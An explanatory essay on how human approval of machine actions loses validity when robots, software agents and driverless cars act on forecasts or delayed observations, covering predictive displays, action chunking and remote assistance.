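# What human approval means when an AI acts on forecasts rather than observations

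## What is approved, and how an approval can stop matching the facts

Human approval is a common safeguard for machines that act on their own. Before a vehicle proceeds, a robot arm moves or a program pays a bill, a person reviews the intended action and allows or refuses it. The *overseer* is that person, or someone who sets the limits within which a machine may act. An *approval* is the overseer's permission for an action, a plan or a range of actions, based on what the overseer saw. Often the overseer saw a *forecast*, which is a model's estimate of a state that nobody has observed, either because it lies in the future or because information about the present is delayed. An *observation* is a measurement of how the world is, or was when the sensor read it. By the time the machine acts, the world may differ from both the forecast and the observation.

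Suppose a driverless car moving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) meets something it cannot make sense of, so it sends a picture to a remote assistant and asks whether it may go on. The picture takes 0.25 seconds to arrive, the assistant takes 3 seconds to look and answer, and the answer takes another 0.25 seconds to travel back. If the car has kept its speed, it is now 35 metres past where it took the picture, and the "yes" may refer to a stretch of road behind it. If it has stopped to wait, its position still matches the picture, though pedestrians and other traffic may have moved.

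These numbers are realistic. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), advice reaches the car on average "a matter of seconds" after the request, and the car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime. The delay can also be much longer in one direction than the other. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, includes answers from another company, Motional, which reported 300 milliseconds from vehicle to assistant and 80 milliseconds back.

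### The timeline of an approval

Every approval of a forecast involves the same six moments. For the car that keeps moving, if its computer makes the forecast at almost the same instant the picture is taken, they occur as follows.

| Moment | In the example | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| World observed | The camera takes the picture | 0 s | 0 m |
| Forecast made | The computer predicts the next few seconds | about 0 s | 0 m |
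| Forecast shown | Picture and prediction reach the assistant's screen | 0.25 s | 2.5 m |
| Approval given | The assistant answers | 3.25 s | 32.5 m |
| Action taken | The answer reaches the car, which carries it out | 3.5 s | 35 m |
| Effect felt | The car is in its new position | later | depends on the manoeuvre |

An approval's age is best counted from the observation it rests on, because the facts can start to change as soon as the camera takes the picture. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) counts this way, so the total includes every delay between the observation and the action. In the example, the approval is 3.5 seconds old when the car uses it, although someone gave it only a quarter of a second earlier. If the facts change before the action takes effect, the result is a *stale approval*.

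Some delay between observing and acting is unavoidable, even with no person involved. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) describes a typical drone whose parts run at different speeds. Its object detector handles about 30 camera frames a second and its motion planner makes about 10 plans a second, but its 3D map refreshes about twice a second, so the planner's map can be half a second old. Software agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are slower still. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the gap between looking and acting averages 6.51 seconds, according to a figure cited in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao et al., 2026).

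The length of the delay does not by itself explain a failure. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports two runs in which such an agent had to click a notification before it vanished. In both, the click came 400 milliseconds after the observation, which was too late. In one run, the notification vanished after the agent had committed to the click, so delivering the click faster would have helped. In the other, the notification had vanished before the agent committed but still appeared in the latest screenshot, so the agent needed a fresher screenshot.

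### Why machines act on forecasts at all

There would be little reason to approve a forecast if a person could see the present and respond at once. Distance can prevent this. *Space Telerobotics* (Fong, Zumbado and colleagues, 2013) gives the round trip for a signal as a few hundred milliseconds for a robot in low Earth orbit and tens of minutes for one on Mars. Speed is also an obstacle, because a car needs several metres to brake and its computer must decide what to do before the car gets there. Other actions allow no second try. Thomas Sheridan, a pioneer of remote control in space, proposed that operators try their commands on a simulator first. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, he describes an operator who tests a command on a computer model of the arm or vehicle, repeats this until satisfied with the outcome, and only then commits the command to the real machine.

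Such a simulator contains a *world model*, which predicts the state that follows from a given state and action. Engineers can write one from the laws of motion, or a program can learn one from data. The computer can feed each predicted state back into the model with the next action to produce a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted states, much like a chess player thinking several moves ahead. The *horizon* is how far ahead the rollout reaches.

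Whether the machine later sticks to its plan or adjusts it matters as much as the forecast. A toaster on a timer runs *open loop*. It carries out a fixed plan, heating for two minutes whatever happens to the bread. An oven with a thermostat runs *closed loop*, turning the heat on or off according to the latest temperature reading. An open-loop machine does what the overseer saw, even if conditions have changed since. Closed-loop control copes far better with surprises, and almost every robot uses it somewhere, but because the machine responds to new conditions, it may do something the overseer never saw when approving the plan.

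### One action, a plan or a range of behaviour

Approvals differ in how much they cover. In the narrowest case, the overseer judges and permits only one action, such as a single payment. Approving a fixed plan takes more foresight. NASA's mission controllers, for example, check long sequences of commands before sending them to Mars rovers, which then work alone for long periods. The controllers therefore approve the last command of the day before they can see how the first one went.

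The widest kind of approval covers a range of behaviour, so the overseer may never see a given action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a typical scheme. Fixed rules first block actions that are always forbidden, a second set of rules lets low-risk actions through, and whatever remains goes to a person. Designers sort the actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage they would do. The scheme is meant to reduce how often the agent asks for approval, and users of software agents plainly want that. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users have moved from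 approving each step to watching and stepping in, and they interrupt the agent in about 9 percent of steps, compared with 5 percent for new users.

Engineers have called that arrangement *supervisory control* since the 1960s. Sheridan developed the idea with W. R. Ferrell by analogy with an office, where a manager gives general instructions and the staff turn them into detailed work and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) divides the human's part into five steps: plan the task, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the result in order to plan better. In the strict sense, the computer closes the loop through its own sensors, with "only blanket authorization and adjustment from the supervisor". In a looser sense, it only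 translates commands into detailed movements and carries them out open loop. The supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, because everything they see and do passes through the computer. Supervisory control gave engineers a way round long delays, since the remote machine can react to a slipping grip or an obstacle without waiting for Earth. It also means that no supervisor knows everything that is going on, which Sheridan and Hennessy treat as a basic feature of such systems.

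### The probability that an approval still holds

A little notation makes the question exact. Let A(s, a) = 1 if the overseer, knowing the true state s, would approve action a, and let A(s, a) = 0 if they would not. The overseer does not know s. They see a forecast, ŝ, and approve a. Later the machine does a′, which may or may not be the same as a, and it does so in state s. The worth of the approval is then

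P( A(s, a′) = 1 | A(ŝ, a) = 1 ).

This is the share of cases, among those where the overseer would approve the forecast, in which they would also approve what the machine actually did if they knew the true situation. If the share is close to 1, approving the forecast is nearly as good as approving the action. For a range of behaviour there is no single a, and the condition becomes that the overseer approved the range based on ŝ.

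Researchers can't measure A directly, and it may differ between overseers, so they use simpler substitutes. Su and colleagues use a function that equals 1 when an action is valid on a given screen, and they call an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but invalid on the screen it reached. Shraga and colleagues use a fixed rule, such as a limit on how many data packets a network may lose. They applied the rule to each adjustment proposed in five simulated systems that change their own settings while running, then applied it again to the same adjustment eight simulator steps later. Depending on the system, between 3.4 and 24.7 percent of the adjustments that passed the first check failed the second, even though the first result had been correct at the time.

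There are four ways in which an approval can fall short, and each calls for a different cure.

The first is a *stale observation*: the machine acts on a measurement that no longer holds, although a newer one would have shown the change. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives an insurance example in which a software agent may approve claims below $5,000 without asking a senior colleague. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was correct when the agent gave it, but the payment would now be wrong. The obvious remedy is to look again before acting. Some systems do this by attaching *validity conditions* to an approval, which are stated facts that must still hold when the machine acts. If one fails, the machine must seek *re-approval*. Looking again can be very effective. In one of Chen and Wang's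 tasks, an agent had to click a moving balloon. At the higher speeds it missed every time, because it chose the right spot for the picture it had seen and the balloon had since moved. Once a program corrected the click to the balloon's latest position, the agent hit it every time, with no change in response time.

*Forecast error* is the difference between the predicted state and the one that occurs. It can arise even when the observation is fresh. For example, a car's computer predicts that a cyclist will go straight on, the assistant approves an overtaking manoeuvre on that basis, and the cyclist turns left. A newer picture helps only by shortening the forecast horizon, and the main remedy is a better model or a more cautious plan. The distinction between forecast error and stale observation is partly a convention, because treating an old picture as current amounts to forecasting that nothing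 has changed. Remote-driving displays that shift the picture to where the vehicle should be by now replace that implicit forecast with an explicit one, and so exchange staleness for forecast error.

With a *changed action*, a′ differs from a. Closed-loop control produces such changes all the time, and many are welcome. If the car brakes for the cyclist instead of overtaking, the assistant would surely agree. Other changes are accidents. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has permission to mark an invoice as paid. The database does so and reports success, but an automatic rule inside it also sends a notification that nobody approved. In another case, a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent pays again, although the overseer approved only one payment. A better forecast of the invoice's status would not have prevented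 either accident.

The last is an *overseer's misjudgement* of what was shown. It doesn't quite fit the formula, which requires that the forecast deserved a "yes" by the overseer's own standards. The machine receives only a click, and people click "yes" to things they would refuse if they read them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. When a forecast gives a full range of possible states with their probabilities, Sheridan reports, operators also tend to keep the average and ignore the spread, which is usually where the danger is.

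Measurements often mix these causes. Shraga and colleagues also had four language models judge proposals in one of their simulators, a network of connected devices. Between 11.5 and 36.8 percent of the proposals the models approved broke the rule eight steps later. That range can't be used to estimate how fast approvals expire, because it includes proposals the models should have rejected at the start.

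### A worked example

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are acceptable and 100 are not. The overseer cannot see which are which and relies on a forecast, which makes 95 percent of the good proposals and 20 percent of the bad ones look acceptable. The overseer therefore approves 855 good proposals and 20 bad ones. Of these 875 approved proposals, 2.3 percent are bad, compared with 10 percent if there were no overseer. The overseer also refuses 45 good proposals.

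The 2.3 percent depends heavily on how many of the proposals were acceptable to begin with. If only 500 of the 1,000 are acceptable, an equally accurate forecast leads the overseer to approve 475 good proposals and 100 bad ones, so more than 17 percent of the approved proposals are bad. An overseer who tires of reading and approves everything gets no benefit from the forecast in either case.

So far the example has ignored time. Suppose the approved proposals wait before the machine acts on them, and the 855 good ones expire at the rates Shraga and colleagues found in their simulators. At the lowest rate, 29 go bad before the machine acts, and the bad share rises from 2.3 to 5.6 percent. At the highest rate, 211 go bad, and the share reaches 26 percent, well above the 10 percent the machine started with.

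## Compensating for delay by showing or acting on a predicted present

A person who steers a machine from a distance approves each movement by commanding it, usually from a picture that is already out of date. The simplest remedy is to move a little, wait to see the result, make a correction and wait again, which engineers call *move-and-wait*. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* (Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya, 2020) reports that people did this when Ferrell and Sheridan had them operate a motor-driven arm with a two-fingered gripper that received their commands late.

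In a still scene, move-and-wait solves the problem of stale approvals. While the operator waits, the picture catches up with the arm, so the operator can base the next command on an observation that is still accurate. Waiting makes the task take longer, however. The survey's formula for task duration adds the delay once for every move and once more at the end, so a six-move job that takes 20 seconds without delay would take 41 seconds with a three-second delay.

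Much shorter delays also slow people down. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team asked operators to move a simulated robot hand to randomly placed targets and added delay to the controls. For the smallest targets (2 cm), the average time rose from about 13 seconds with no added delay to 26 seconds at 200 milliseconds and 62 seconds at 800 milliseconds. That is roughly an extra minute for each second of delay, although each average comes from only ten trials. The operators overshot, waited and reversed. Reducing the delay below about 100 milliseconds helped little. Surgeons who placed coronary stents by remote robot seem to have tolerated longer delays. According to Farajiparvar and colleagues, delays of 100 to 250 milliseconds made no significant difference to them, and their performance suffered only above 400 milliseconds.

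### Drawing the machine where it should be

A *predictive display* shows where a remote machine should be now, so the operator doesn't have to wait for delayed video. Sheridan (1984), in *Review of Teleoperator Research*, describes an early version for a remote arm or vehicle. The operator's control signals go both to the machine and to a computer model of it at the operator's end. The model responds immediately, and the computer draws the model's outline over the delayed video.

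Suppose signals take one second each way. When the operator pushes the lever, the outline moves at once, the real arm moves a second later, and the video shows that movement after another second. If the model was right, an operator who holds still for two seconds will see the video line up with the outline. Any remaining gap between them is the forecast error.

Sheridan reports that the display reliably shortened a variety of handling tasks by "50-150 percent" at delays of one to three seconds. A task's time can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the saving is presumably given as a share of the shorter time. On that reading, a task that took one minute with the outline took 1.5 to 2.5 minutes without it.

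In *The phantom robot*, Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990) replaced the outline with a detailed moving image of an industrial arm, laid over the camera view. The operator steered this phantom in real time against a still picture of the task, and the real arm followed after the delay. In a preliminary experiment with a very simple tapping task, the display helped significantly when the delay was long, and the gain came while the arm was moving freely. They concluded that operators would need two views or a stereoscopic picture for general work in three dimensions.

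Both limits make sense. A model of the arm's shape and joints is enough to predict where the arm will be in empty air. Once the arm touches something, the outcome also depends on whether the object gives, slips or resists. In a flat picture, the phantom's finger can also appear to rest on a peg when it is actually in front of the peg.

Costi, Scimeca and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Analysis of Model-Based Predictive Shared Control for Delayed Operation*, tried to forecast touch. Five people lowered a robot arm onto a cube and judged from a map of pressure readings whether the cube was hard or soft, with delays of 0, 2 and 4 seconds. With only the delayed readings, they could not stop the arm where they wanted, and it swung widely up and down. In another condition, the screen also showed a predicted pressure map, which the computer built from earlier touches of the two cubes. In a third,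 called shared control, the computer also steered the arm towards a useful height, more strongly where its predictions had been more accurate.

Shared control gave the best accuracy and task time. But the experiment favored the forecast, because the computer received the arm's true position without delay. Everyone also went through the conditions in the same order, starting with unaided control, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Costi and colleagues also note that large prediction errors undermine users' trust, and an operator in full control can ignore a forecast they don't trust.

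### Taking the delay out of the loop

The idea behind Sheridan's outline has an exact form in control engineering, the *Smith predictor*. Prakash, Vignati and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle Teleoperation*, apply it to remote driving. Let u be the driver's steering command and let P stand for the vehicle, treated as a rule that turns commands into positions. A driver sitting in the car would see Pu. Let P′ be the computer's model of the vehicle, and let D mean "delayed by one round trip", so that a remote driver without help sees DPu. The Smith predictor shows the driver this instead:

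feedback = DPu + P′u − DP′u

The first term is the delayed measurement. The computer adds the model's current output to it and subtracts the model's output from one round trip ago. If the model is exact (P′ = P), the first and last terms cancel and the driver sees Pu, just as in the car.

To see why this steadies the steering, treat the driver as a rule too, H, which turns the gap between the desired position r and the feedback into a command. (Real drivers are less regular than this, and the algebra assumes a linear system.) Solving for the command gives

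without a predictor: u = Hr / (1 + HPD)

with an exact model: u = Hr / (1 + HP)

The D in the first denominator can make the steering unstable. Each correction responds to an old error, and its effect comes back late, when it may prompt another correction in the opposite direction. With an exact model, D disappears from the loop. Commands still take time to reach the vehicle, so everything happens slightly later, but this constant lag doesn't cause instability.

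With an inexact model, the denominator becomes 1 + H(P′ + (P − P′)D). The delay is back in the loop, multiplied by the difference between the vehicle and the model. What this does to the picture is easy to work out. Let m(t) be the gap between the vehicle's true response and the model's at time t, and let τ be the round-trip delay. The late measurement corrects the model, but only for the gap as it was one round trip ago. The error on the screen is therefore

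m(t) − m(t − τ)

A constant error in the model's position cancels out. If the vehicle is always 0.5 metres per second faster than the model, the gap between them keeps growing, but with a delay of 0.26 seconds the display is never off by more than 0.13 metres. However, the display does not yet reflect any effect of a gust of wind that began within the last round trip.

Prakash and colleagues tested this with 17 drivers, all researchers, on a simulated track at 22 km/h. Commands took 60 milliseconds to reach the vehicle, and pictures took about 200 to come back, with some variation. The simulated car followed a detailed model of vehicle motion, while the predictor used a much simpler one. In dry corners and a double lane change, the predictor cut the drivers' typical distance from the centre line by 54 to 71 percent compared with delay alone. Removing the delay cut it by less, 40 to 61 percent.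 On a wet road, the predictor cut it by 50 percent and removing the delay cut it by 62 percent. In a strong side wind, which the predictor's model did not include, the predictor cut it by only 22 percent, while removing the delay cut it by 56 percent.

The same study also tested a system in which the driver's wheel set a position and heading for the car to reach about a second later, instead of sending steering commands. An onboard controller worked out the steering and speed from the car's current state. In the side wind, this cut the deviation by 66 percent. With this system, the driver approves the target position and heading but leaves the manoeuvre to the controller, which sometimes slowed the car automatically to keep it on the path. The simulator gave the controller perfect information about the car's state, which a real car would have to estimate.

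### A braking car and a pedestrian

Some displays use a cruder forecast, *constant-velocity extrapolation*, which assumes that the vehicle has kept its last observed speed and direction. Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second when it sends a picture, and at that instant it starts to brake at 6 m/s². The forecast leaves out the braking, so after a delay of τ seconds it puts the car too far ahead by

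½ × 6 × τ² metres

The forecast's error grows with the square of the delay, from about 0.07 metres at 150 milliseconds to about 1.5 metres at 700 milliseconds. The forecast is still much more accurate than the old picture, which would put the car about 1.4 metres too far back after 150 milliseconds and about 5.5 metres too far back after 700.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road just after the car sends the picture. At a normal walking pace, they cover about a metre in 700 milliseconds. The forecast shows the car in roughly the right place, but the road looks empty. Replacing constant velocity with a perfect model of the car would remove the 1.5 metres of error, but the pedestrian would still be missing. Avoiding the pedestrian requires either a newer picture or a car that brakes for pedestrians by itself.

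### What the driving experiments found

*Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) reviews several experiments that found clear benefits from predictive displays at long delays. In one, Brudnak (2016) used a simulated rural course and a delay of 500 milliseconds, with only five runs in each condition. The delay lowered average speed by 30 percent and raised deviation from the path by 148 percent compared with no delay. A predictive display brought speed back to within about 9 percent of the no-delay level, but deviation stayed about 60 percent above it.

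Dybvik and colleagues (2021) had 57 people manoeuvre a real remote-controlled vehicle into a marked zone. At a delay of 700 milliseconds, a predictive display improved their performance by 20 percent but did not significantly reduce their mental workload. Self-described gamers gained nearly twice as much.

Musicant and colleagues found no such benefit at 150 milliseconds. In their study, 29 students drove through a simulated town with pedestrians, traffic lights, obstacles to overtake and oncoming traffic. Each student drove with a delay of 50 milliseconds, with 150 milliseconds, and with 150 milliseconds plus a display that extended the car's image to where the car would be if its velocity stayed constant. The picture stayed current but the car responded late to commands, which produces the same total lag between an event and the car's reaction as a late picture would. Neither the longer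 delay nor the display significantly changed driving times, navigation errors or workload.

There were no crashes at 50 milliseconds and three in each of the other two conditions. With 29 drivers, those numbers are too small to show that the extra delay is safe or that the display does nothing to prevent crashes. Drivers braked harder with the display than at the 50-millisecond baseline in two situations. In one of them, turning left across traffic, peak braking was 2.2 times as strong. The length of the overlay is speed multiplied by delay, so it vanishes when the car stops and reappears as the car pulls away. Musicant and colleagues suggest that drivers may brake harder because this makes the car seem further into the junction than they intended.

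Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in how much the delay impaired driving. With a half-second delay, Brudnak's drivers were nearly a third slower, so a predictive display had a lot of room to improve their performance. A delay of 150 milliseconds caused hardly any measurable loss. In an earlier motorway-style experiment from Musicant's group, driving was also stable at 150 milliseconds and deteriorated significantly only at 250.

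Whether a predictive display helps also depends on the task. In a small road test without other road users, which Musicant and colleagues also review, five people drove at 10 km/h through corners and lane changes with delays of only 70 to 150 milliseconds, and a predictive display reduced their deviation from the path. To keep to a path, a driver mostly needs to know the position of their own vehicle. Deciding whether to turn in front of an oncoming car depends on what that car does, which the overlay doesn't show. Results also differed by task in an experiment by Graf and colleagues (2020) with a delay of 400 milliseconds. Its 32 participants hit fewer cones when changing lanes with a predictive display, but they stopped closer to a stop line without it.

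The evidence therefore supports predictive displays for continuous steering at delays of around half a second, but gives little support for using them in town traffic over a good connection. Most of the positive results come from small groups on courses without traffic.

### When the whole picture is a forecast

Video generators could in principle replace the delayed picture with a predicted one that includes other traffic. In *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) tested five publicly available models on simulated driving. Each model had to predict the next eight frames of a video running at 15 frames a second, or about half a second. Three models received the previous nine frames, and two received only the latest one. Khalil and Kwon did not train the models for the task or speed them up.

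All five models were far too slow to keep up with the video, which allows about 67 milliseconds per frame. They needed 10 to 31 seconds to predict half a second of video, 20 to 60 times too long. The fastest, Stable Video Diffusion, was also among the least accurate, with an average error of about 80 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The most accurate was the smaller version of LTX-Video, with an error of 11.6 at the higher resolution. The larger version did worse, at 19.6. Khalil and Kwon did not compare the models with repeating the last frame or shifting it to allow for the car's motion, so it isn't clear that even the best model beats those methods, which need far less computation.

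Training and faster hardware may well solve the speed problem. Accuracy is harder to judge, because the errors that matter most barely change an average over all pixels. At the higher resolution, a frame has about 164,000 pixels, and a distant pedestrian might fill 400 of them. If a model left the pedestrian out and got each of those pixels wrong by 100 brightness levels, the average error would rise by only about 0.25, while the best model's average error is 11.6. A frame that omits a person can therefore score better than a slightly blurred frame that shows everyone.

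Khalil and Kwon tested no human operators, but their generated frames could mislead one. With Sheridan's display, the operator can easily tell the computed lines from the video and can pause to check whether they agree. In a generated frame, everything looks like video. If a van hides part of the pavement, the model may fill in the road beyond it with plausible empty tarmac as the view changes, and nothing in the picture marks that stretch as a guess. The operator would approve driving on, which would be the right decision if the picture were accurate. Sheridan's cruder display at least gives the operator a reason to be careful. Keeping the last real frame visible next to the generated one would restore some of that caution, but the operator would then have two pictures to watch.

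### Robots that allow for their own computing time

A robot can face a delay even without an operator or network, because its own computer takes time to choose an action. This is a serious problem for *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured one such model, π0.5, on different computers. The model took 76 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card and 1.4 seconds on a low-power computer that fits on a robot.

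To avoid a pause before every small movement, these models produce an *action chunk*, a sequence of actions carried out in order. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) used chunks of 50 actions at 20 milliseconds each, or one second of movement. Within a chunk the robot runs open loop. In the simplest arrangement, *synchronous inference*, the robot carries out part of a chunk, stops, takes a new picture, computes the next chunk and moves again, so a computer does what the operator does in move-and-wait.

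With *asynchronous inference*, the robot computes the next chunk while still carrying out the current one. This removes the pauses, but the new chunk is based on an old observation. If the computation takes d steps, the robot has made d more movements by the time the new chunk is ready, so the first d actions in that chunk are useless. The two chunks may also conflict. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk takes an arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, so switching between them halfway produces a violent jerk.

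Their solution, *real-time chunking*, works a little like restoring a damaged photograph by filling in the missing part to match the rest. Suppose the robot has carried out 25 of its 50 planned actions when it starts computing the next chunk, and the computation should take six more steps. The method sets the first six actions of the new chunk to those the robot will carry out from the old plan in the meantime. It pulls the next 19 towards the old plan, less and less strongly, and leaves the last 25 free. The new chunk continues the movement under way while taking the latest image into account.

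Black and colleagues tried this on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. They ran 480 trials across the methods, with up to 200 milliseconds of added delay. With real-time chunking, the robot completed as much work per minute at the longest delay as at the shortest, whereas its rate fell steadily as delay increased with synchronous inference. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the arms shake so badly at the longer delays that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

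The method has to estimate its delay in advance, and Black and colleagues cautiously used the longest recent delay. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) notes that the delay is hard to estimate precisely because it varies with the network, the graphics processor's workload and the queue of waiting commands. A smooth join also doesn't make a robot quick to respond. During the fixed stretch, the robot carries on as planned whatever the newest picture shows. *FASTER* (2026) criticises earlier work for concentrating on smoothness and neglecting reaction time.

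Real-time chunking holds the robot to its committed actions but still computes new ones from its old position. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun et al., 2025) adds a forecast of the position. If a gripper is at 10 cm and will move forward 1 cm twice before the new chunk takes over, the computer plans from 12 cm. The camera image is still old, and Tang and colleagues state that the future environment remains unknown. Existing models relied too little on the robot's position for this to work without further training. They were therefore trained on examples that paired the same image with several later positions and the correct actions for each, so that they could not get the actions right from the image alone.

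With a delay of four steps, VLASH succeeded in 81.7 percent of attempts in a simulator of fast tasks such as throwing and catching, compared with 51.2 percent for asynchronous inference without compensation. The position forecast in that test came from running the simulator forward with fresh random noise, and the simulator is a better world model than most robots have. LIBERO is a benchmark of simulated household tasks in which little moves by itself. On LIBERO, the π0.5 model succeeded 96.8 percent of the time without delay, and with VLASH it succeeded 97.1 percent of the time at a delay of two steps and 94.6 percent at three.

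A real robot using VLASH returned 11 of 20 table-tennis serves, while the same robot returned none with synchronous inference, uncompensated asynchronous inference or real-time chunking. VLASH succeeded without explicitly forecasting the ball partly because the robot took new observations often. Tang and colleagues calculated that, in a similar set-up, the longest possible time between an event and the robot's response was 59 milliseconds, compared with 559 for a robot that finishes half a second of movement before observing again.

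On slower computers, a forecast of the robot's own position is not enough. Yang and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict how the main model would represent the whole scene after the committed actions. With this network, the success rate on LIBERO was 14.8 percent higher than VLASH's. The forecast covers what the robot's movements do to the scene, such as a drawer sliding open as the arm pulls it. It can't account for a person who is about to reach in from outside the picture, and LIBERO can't test for such cases because little moves in it except the robot and the objects it handles.

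The network also estimates how reliable its forecast is. While the estimate stays above a threshold, the robot saves time by acting on the forecast alone; otherwise, it takes a new picture. This method depends on the estimate falling when something unexpected happens, but the network can't detect the event from a picture the robot didn't take.

*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares four ways of dealing with the delay, including one that makes no forecast. In that one, a small network uses the newest observation at every step to correct the next action in the chunk. The table gives approximate success rates on LIBERO with a smaller model, SmolVLA. A delay of 20 steps is 0.4 seconds for a robot that makes 50 movements a second.

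| Method | What it uses to bridge the delay | No delay | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Nothing | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | The actions already committed | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking learned in training | The actions already committed | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH | The robot's own later position | 57–61% | 56% |
| Correction at every step | The newest observation | 70% | 58% |

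The VLASH figures are an upper bound, because Agouzoul's program took the robot's true later position from recorded demonstrations instead of predicting it. Correction at every step also had an advantage, because its observations were always current. It performed best from a delay of four steps onwards, beating the next-best method by about ten percentage points until the delay reached 20 steps. In a simulator with faster movement, it solved more than 90 percent of tasks at a delay of eight steps, while the uncompensated robot solved fewer than 40 percent. So when a robot can observe again at every step, doing so seems to work better than forecasting its own position. But if a person approved the chunk of actions beforehand, the robot may carry out none of them exactly as computed.

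## Driverless cars that ask a remote person before proceeding

A driverless car steers and brakes from fresh sensor readings many times a second, and no remote person approves those movements. But when a scene is confusing, the car can send a question to a person in an office, who supplies information or advice while the car's software does the driving. The industry calls this *remote assistance*. In February 2026 Edward J. Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how they run it. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can advise a truck but have no means of steering it (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Most of the others gave similar answers.

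### From the question to the answer

According to Motional's reply to Markey, a car that meets something unusual, such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, comes to a safe stop and sends the remote centre a description of the situation and its own plan. An agent, who can see through the car's exterior cameras and sensors, approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked area. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if its software finds it safe. If an object is in the way, the car stays where it is, whatever the agent advised.

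Many requests involve no plan. Waymo's agents sometimes only check whether a car is occupied or clean. Answering a factual question isn't formally an approval, but it works as one if the car waits for the answer before moving.

The final check can correct an approval that is out of date. Waymo's reply mentions a car that delayed taking a suggested route, even though the assistant had approved it, because the car's own short-term forecast had a cyclist about to enter it. If no answer comes, Aurora's trucks are supposed to do something safe by themselves, such as pulling off the freeway.

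In *remote driving*, a person works the controls, so the delays that predictive displays are meant to hide directly affect how well they can control the car. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take over a car that is moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. According to research cited by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets an agent prompt a car stopped in a lane of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

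### Milliseconds on the network, seconds at the desk

Markey asked each company for its average and worst delays. The table gives the one-way figures that his office collected.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | not given |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not given |
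| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | not given |
| Zoox | not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | not given | not given |

Markey had asked how long it takes from the car's request until a person starts to deal with it, and from the person's input until the car acts. These figures cover only the part of that time signals spend travelling. Waymo distinguishes this travel time from its average of "a matter of seconds", which also includes the time an agent needs to review the request and respond.

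Suppose the whole exchange takes five seconds. Signal transmission accounts for about 0.3 seconds of that with an agent in the United States and about 0.5 with an agent in the Philippines. Moving the agent from the Philippines to Michigan would therefore save 0.2 seconds, in which a pedestrian walks about 30 centimetres. In the full five seconds, the same pedestrian walks about 7 metres, enough to cross two lanes. Markey's office emphasizes the longer delay to Waymo's overseas staff. That emphasis would be justified for remote driving, but in remote assistance most of the delay comes from the time the person takes to respond. The office also notes that neither research nor any federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. An average can also hide some very slow answers, and none of the companies published a worst case for the whole exchange.

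The car doesn't necessarily wait for the agent's answer. According to Waymo, its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests by themselves before an agent answers. A late answer then refers to a situation that is over. For example, if a van blocks the lane, the car may ask for a way round, but the van drives off and the car continues before the agent suggests a detour. The car can discard that suggestion without harm. Waymo says that its software keeps checking suggestions against current conditions, but doesn't explain in its letter how the software matches a late answer to the scene it was about.

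Waymo reasonably presents this as a sign of how little the cars depend on people. It also means that the answers the cars do use come disproportionately from scenes the software could not resolve within several seconds. The software's own check on the answer is likely to be weakest in those scenes.

The harm from an outdated answer also depends on what the answer was. If an agent reports that a school bus has its signals on and the bus then switches them off, the car may wait a little longer than it needs to. If the agent reports that the signals are off and they then come on, the car may drive past children getting on the bus.

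### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, received a dangerous wrong answer from a remote person. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

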